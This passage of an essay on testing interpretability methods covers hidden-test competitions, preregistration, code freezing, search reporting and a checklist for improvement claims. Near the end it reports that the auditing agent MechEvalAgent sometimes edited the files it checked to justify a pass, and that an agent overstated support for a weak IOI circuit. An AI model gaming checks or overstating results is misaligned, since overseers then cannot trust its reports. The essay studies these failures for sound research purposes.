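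New testbeds built in the same way as old ones can have the same quirks. If InterpBench's training procedure does produce unusually small gradients, the methods that have an advantage on the public models will also have one on a hundred secret models trained that way. Organisers should therefore also vary how they build testbeds, for example by using several training procedures.

A competition with hidden tasks needs many of them to separate good methods. In MIB's public results, EAP-IG's lead over EAP in CMD varied across the four tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.024. If hidden tasks varied as much, it would take about 23 of them for an average lead of 0.01 to be statistically significant. Three or four hidden tasks could reveal a complete failure, such as the path-based method's on Qwen, but could not show which of two working methods is better.

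### Running costs, leaks and ageing

In MIB, entrants pay for the computing needed to find circuits, and the organisers pay only for scoring them. This makes a leaderboard affordable for academics, whose money comes mostly from fellowships and research grants, but it also leaves gaps in the results. The edge-selection team covered nine of the eleven combinations of task and model, and the other two circuit teams covered three each. Arad and colleagues note that the missing scores could be due to limited memory, time or access to GPUs. The organisers could fill the gaps by running everyone's code, but they would then have to pay for finding the circuits too.

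A private set also becomes less secret as people use it. Between the call for entries on 14 May 2025 and the deadline on 1 August, a team could submit about 22 times. If all 22 entries had a true success rate of 90% and made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 8 points above its true rate on 50 questions and about 2 points above it on 1,000. The gap would be smaller if the entries made similar errors. The weekly limit on submissions slows this down, and publishing a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, as the Ladder does, would reduce it further.

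Private data can also leak by routes other than the scores. The variable-finding track accepts Python code, which organisers should run without internet access so that it can't send the data out. People can leak the data too. Arad and Belinkov, two of the eight people who wrote the organisers' report, also co-wrote the edge-selection entry. Nothing suggests that they used the private data, but readers wouldn't have to wonder if a rule kept entrants away from the private files.

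Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't rerun a private evaluation and can only check whether the published numbers are consistent. Such a check reveals the mislabelled baselines. It also shows that the path-based method's third result is under arithmetic in the CMD table but under multiple choice in the CPR table, so one of the two is probably in the wrong column. Publishing the private data after a competition ends would let others check the scores, but would require preparing a new set.

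A benchmark's models also become outdated. MIB's newest language models date from 2024 and its largest has 8 billion parameters, so a good score is weak evidence of how a method would perform on the much larger models that people now want to understand. Replacing all the models at once would make new results impossible to compare with old ones. Organisers could replace one or two at a time and rerun earlier methods on the new models, but only if they had kept the code for those methods.

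The MIB leaderboard was to stay open after 2025, but BlackboxNLP's pages for the 2026 workshop list no second competition. Instead, BlackboxNLP (2026) invited people to take a published interpretability result and test it with stronger baselines, on other models and tasks, or with parts of the method removed. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) also asked for random baselines and effect sizes, and mentioned the concern that popular methods give plausible explanations even of randomly initialised networks. Such a replication can work as a private test without a host or a secret dataset if the original developers had no say in the new models and tasks and had not tuned on them. However, the replicators could try several models and report only the one on which the method fails.

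## Preregistering the evaluation and reporting the search

A developer who tests a finished method on new models can still try several comparisons and report the most flattering one. Suppose the method is no better than its rival, and the developer compares them on three metrics under each of two kinds of ablation, for six comparisons in total. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant lead for the method and the comparisons are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Preregistration means writing down the comparison, and how to judge it, before seeing any results.

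### Preregistration and registered reports

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. They can still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why. Readers can then tell which results came from planned tests and which the researchers noticed during the study.

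In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the experiments are run, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. That promise prevents publication bias, the tendency of failed experiments to stay unpublished. Early review can also catch a design flaw before anyone pays for the computing. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes an analysis of 113 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, in which 61% of 296 hypotheses were not confirmed, compared with the usual 5% to 20% in those fields. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier hypotheses.

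Preregistering the evaluation and reporting the search keep the final comparison from becoming part of the search, but they don't stop a method from overfitting during development. The final comparison therefore still needs new tasks or models.

### What to fix in advance

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits the preregistration plan into two parts. Before training, researchers specify the question, data, metrics and baselines. After developing the model but before testing it, they record the final model, its settings and seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first part. A developer who has already tuned a method on IOI can still write the second part and choose new testbeds.

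The plan should start with a precise claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should name the quantity they are estimating and the intervention they use. A typical circuit experiment supports a claim about how one kind of ablation affects the output on the tested prompts, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is the only possible explanation.

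Settings are harder to fix in advance, because a threshold that suits GPT-2 may not suit a larger model. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of the values. Circuit size also needs a rule for choosing it, since *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) warns that its own cut-off is arbitrary and that a different cut-off could give a very different size.

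Researchers also need to decide what would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability study with numerical pass marks, points out that without them a failed claim can be weakened without anyone noticing. Researchers need to choose the smallest difference that matters separately from the smallest reliable difference, which depends only on noise. With enough tasks, one method's lead over another can be reliable but too small to matter.

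### A sample plan

Suppose a developer has built a circuit-finding method on IOI in GPT-2 small and wants to show that it beats EAP-IG with inputs, the best method on average in MIB. All the details below are invented.

| Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | On tasks with one-token answers, the new method has a lower circuit-model distance (CMD) than EAP-IG with inputs. |
| Already seen | Scores of 140 versions on IOI in GPT-2 small, and no results on other tasks or models. |
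| Method version | The code in one named commit, with a hash of every file. |
| Settings | The best of 20 listed options on each task's validation prompts, chosen by a script in the frozen code. |
| Ablation and metric | Activations from the counterfactual prompt; CMD at MIB's ten circuit sizes. |
| Models | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). |
| Tasks | Twelve, drawn at random after registration from a published list of 30 that both models can do. IOI is not on the list. |
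| Baselines | EAP-IG with inputs, also with 20 options; EAP; random circuits. |
| Repeats | Three seeds, each with a fresh sample of training prompts, for every method, task and model. |
| Failed runs | Any run that crashes or takes over 24 hours gets the random circuits' score. |
| Analysis | Average the lead over seeds and models within each task, then compute a 95% confidence interval across the twelve tasks. |
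| Success | An average lead of at least 0.02, with the whole interval above zero. |
| Failure | The whole interval below 0.02. |
| Undecided | Any other result. |

A lead of 0.02 is a little under a third of EAP-IG's average CMD in MIB, 0.068. If the lead varies across tasks as much as EAP-IG's lead over EAP did in MIB, with a standard deviation of 0.024, the interval will extend about 0.015 on either side of the average. If the leads are also normally distributed, a method with a true lead of 0.03 would succeed about nine times in ten. A method with no true lead would almost never succeed, but it would meet the definition of failure only about three times in four. These probabilities are rough because the standard deviation comes from four tasks and a different pair of methods.

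### How it has fared so far

NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the argument and experimental design, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. The 2020 proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers, none about circuits or sparse autoencoders.

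In language research, van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive in 2021 and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a preregistration of their own. To encourage the practice, they drafted forms with questions for researchers to answer in advance. The form for reproductions covers what would count as success or failure, the margin of error, and how much effort the researchers will spend. It would suit anyone replicating an interpretability result.

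Hofman and colleagues tried their template on six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one choice of variables or data processing. When the researchers asked what they would do if test accuracy was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but filling in the template doesn't guarantee that people understand its purpose.

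Preregistered interpretability studies are rare. The few examples here all date from 2026, and in several of them the main prediction failed:

- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) examined a measure of curvature in the activations of Google's Gemma model. The result was the reverse of the prediction.
- *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, could read information about an option that the model had not chosen. It scored close to chance on 293 new pairs of examples. The researchers recorded the hypothesis as not met and ruled out using the same test set to choose new methods.
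- *Not One Belief* (2026) compared a probe for correct answers with the confidence that a model expressed in words. Both hypotheses failed, and the researchers labelled nearly everything else in the paper exploratory.
- *HiPACE* (2026) studied feature absorption in SAEs. Its preregistered measure gave a correlation of 0.41 in the wrong direction, which the researchers traced to the sizes of the feature families. They developed a replacement on one part of the data and froze it before scoring the rest. The replacement has been tested on only one model, Pythia-160M.

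*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) has the most useful design for testing generalization. It froze six predictions, the pass marks and the held-out data before testing each model, then repeated the test on further models. It used lessons from earlier models to set the later pass marks, so the repeats aren't fully independent.

These studies show that interpretability researchers can preregister a study and publish a failure. None was designed to test whether one circuit-finding or SAE method beats another on new testbeds, and there is no direct evidence yet on how much preregistration would change method rankings.

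### Objections and replies

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the objections as a dialogue. One objection is that much good research starts without a hypothesis, so it can't be planned in advance. The reply is that exploratory work doesn't need to be preregistered. A developer can try anything on IOI for a year and preregister only the final comparison. Søgaard and colleagues still worry that preregistration could become a badge of honour that pushes students towards safe, incremental projects. They would require it only for confirmatory work where a false positive would have serious consequences. By that standard, preregistration makes more sense for a claim that a method can detect dangerous behaviour in a deployed model than for a small gain on a toy benchmark.

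Another objection is that researchers can write the plan after seeing the results, and a time stamp can't rule this out. They can at least declare what they have already seen. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), for example, disclosed in its registration that one model's accuracy on two benchmarks was already known. But this relies on honesty. It is safer to use material that doesn't exist yet, such as the next model a named company releases. The random draw in the sample plan also helps, because a developer who had seen all 30 tasks still couldn't choose the twelve favourable ones.

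The problem is worse when the models are public, since anyone can run the test first. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that public data is usually acceptable as long as the system's outputs and scores don't exist yet. Søgaard and colleagues note that a stricter rule requiring registration before any data collection would allow only one preregistered study per dataset. For circuit-finding, new prompts are much easier to produce than new models, so private test sets remain the stronger protection. Researchers who worry that a rival will copy their idea can keep the registration private until they publish.

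Søgaard and colleagues also point out that negative results are hard to establish, because an idea that fails in one experiment might succeed with another implementation. This matters less for the sample plan, which tests a claim about one frozen version of a method. If that version fails, the developer can improve the method, but the next test needs new tasks.

### Freezing the code and running once

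A lighter alternative is to freeze the code, run it once on new models and report the results, whatever they are. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan as a time-stamped commit in the project's repository. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, saved hashes of the system, every baseline command, the data, the scoring code and the hypotheses before producing any test output. One prediction then held on one set of questions and failed on another.

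*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measures damage done by AI agents, has rules that would work well for interpretability methods:

- Use only development models for debugging, and never run even one test case on a held-out model.
- Run the held-out models last, and read the results only when all the runs have finished.
- If anyone fixes the test code after a held-out model has run, that model no longer counts as held out.
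- Name a replacement model in advance.

The third rule is strict, but it guards against a common bias. Developers look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing, so even honest fixes tend to raise scores.

Freezing files locally provides weaker evidence than registering them publicly. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) acknowledges that its published hashes show that the files are unchanged but not when the researchers froze them. Posting the hash on a site run by someone else solves this, but a developer could still freeze five versions and mention only the one that passed. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a catalogue of attempts that researchers can add to but not delete from.

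### Reporting the search

Even without a preregistered plan, developers should report how many versions of the method they scored, on which testbeds, and how they chose the winner. A reader can use the number of versions and the noise in the scores to estimate how much selection inflated the winning score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers routinely ask how many configurations the researchers tested. A saved log makes them easy to count for automated searches. People working by hand can count the runs in their experiment tracker, and even a rough figure such as "between 100 and 200" is useful.

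They should give the same information for the baselines. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers may tune their own approach more carefully than its rivals. Suppose two SAE methods are equally good and their versions differ only through noise of 0.021, as in the earlier TPP example. The best of 100 versions of the new method would beat a single run of the old one by 0.053 on average. If the developer also took the best of 20 versions of the old method, the expected lead would fall to 0.014. With 100 versions of each, it would be zero, although both scores would still be too high.

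Developers should also report results on every testbed they tried, including those they abandoned. If a method won on IOI and Greater-Than but lost on Docstring, leaving out Docstring makes a mixed result look like a consistent win. They should report their exact settings too. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce a study of how a language model plans rhymes. The original study gave neither the strength of its interventions nor the baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to work out the settings themselves.

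### Running the code behind a paper

Readers can't tell from a paper alone whether the code does what the paper describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. A separate agent tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

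They tested it on 30 projects. Ten were AI agents' attempts to replicate known results, ten were AI agents' answers to open questions, and ten were published projects by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code, results and conclusions were consistent with each other. The most common consistency failure was a lack of error bars or significance tests.

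Some of the problems were serious. An agent replicating the IOI work reported strong support for its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, the reported correlation of 0.66 was computed on only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

The headline failure rates are based on strict criteria. A project failed a check if any of three MechEvalAgent runs failed it, and the reproducibility checks include whether the code contains repetition. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers had not, so the two agreed on about half of all the problems found. When MechEvalAgent couldn't run code, its agreement with the reviewers on individual checks fell from above 80% to about 45%. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors,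 and each project had only one reviewer. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the files it was checking so that it could justify a pass.

Its test of generalization is too lenient to detect an overfitted method. A finding passes if it holds for at least one example on a new model, and the agent may try up to three times to find a suitable model or dataset, which amounts to a small search for a favourable testbed. The system is better suited to checking that frozen code runs, matches the plan and produces the reported numbers, but someone else still has to choose the new tasks and models.

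### A checklist for judging a claim of improvement

- **The claim.** Find the exact score, ablation and rival.
- **Noise.** Check that the lead exceeds the differences between reruns with new seeds, including retraining where the method involves training.
- **The search.** Look for the number of versions tried. If the paper doesn't give one, assume dozens and ask for a rerun of the winner.
- **The rival.** Check that it had similar tuning effort and a suitable ablation.
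- **What was new.** Check that the tasks, models or kind of testbed were new, not just the prompts.
- **Independent tests.** Count tasks and models, not prompts, and treat variants of one task as related. Look at the worst result as well as the average.
- **The answer key.** Find out who made it, with which ablation, and whether the developers used it to choose settings.
- **Simple baselines.** Look for random, black-box and simple-rule baselines, and for a test on an untrained network if the method trains a powerful function.
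- **Timing.** See whether the researchers chose the tasks, metric and definition of failure before they saw the results, and whether anyone else can confirm the date.
- **The code.** Run it on one model that the paper doesn't mention, chosen before looking at any results. If that isn't possible, treat the claim as limited to the testbeds in the paper.
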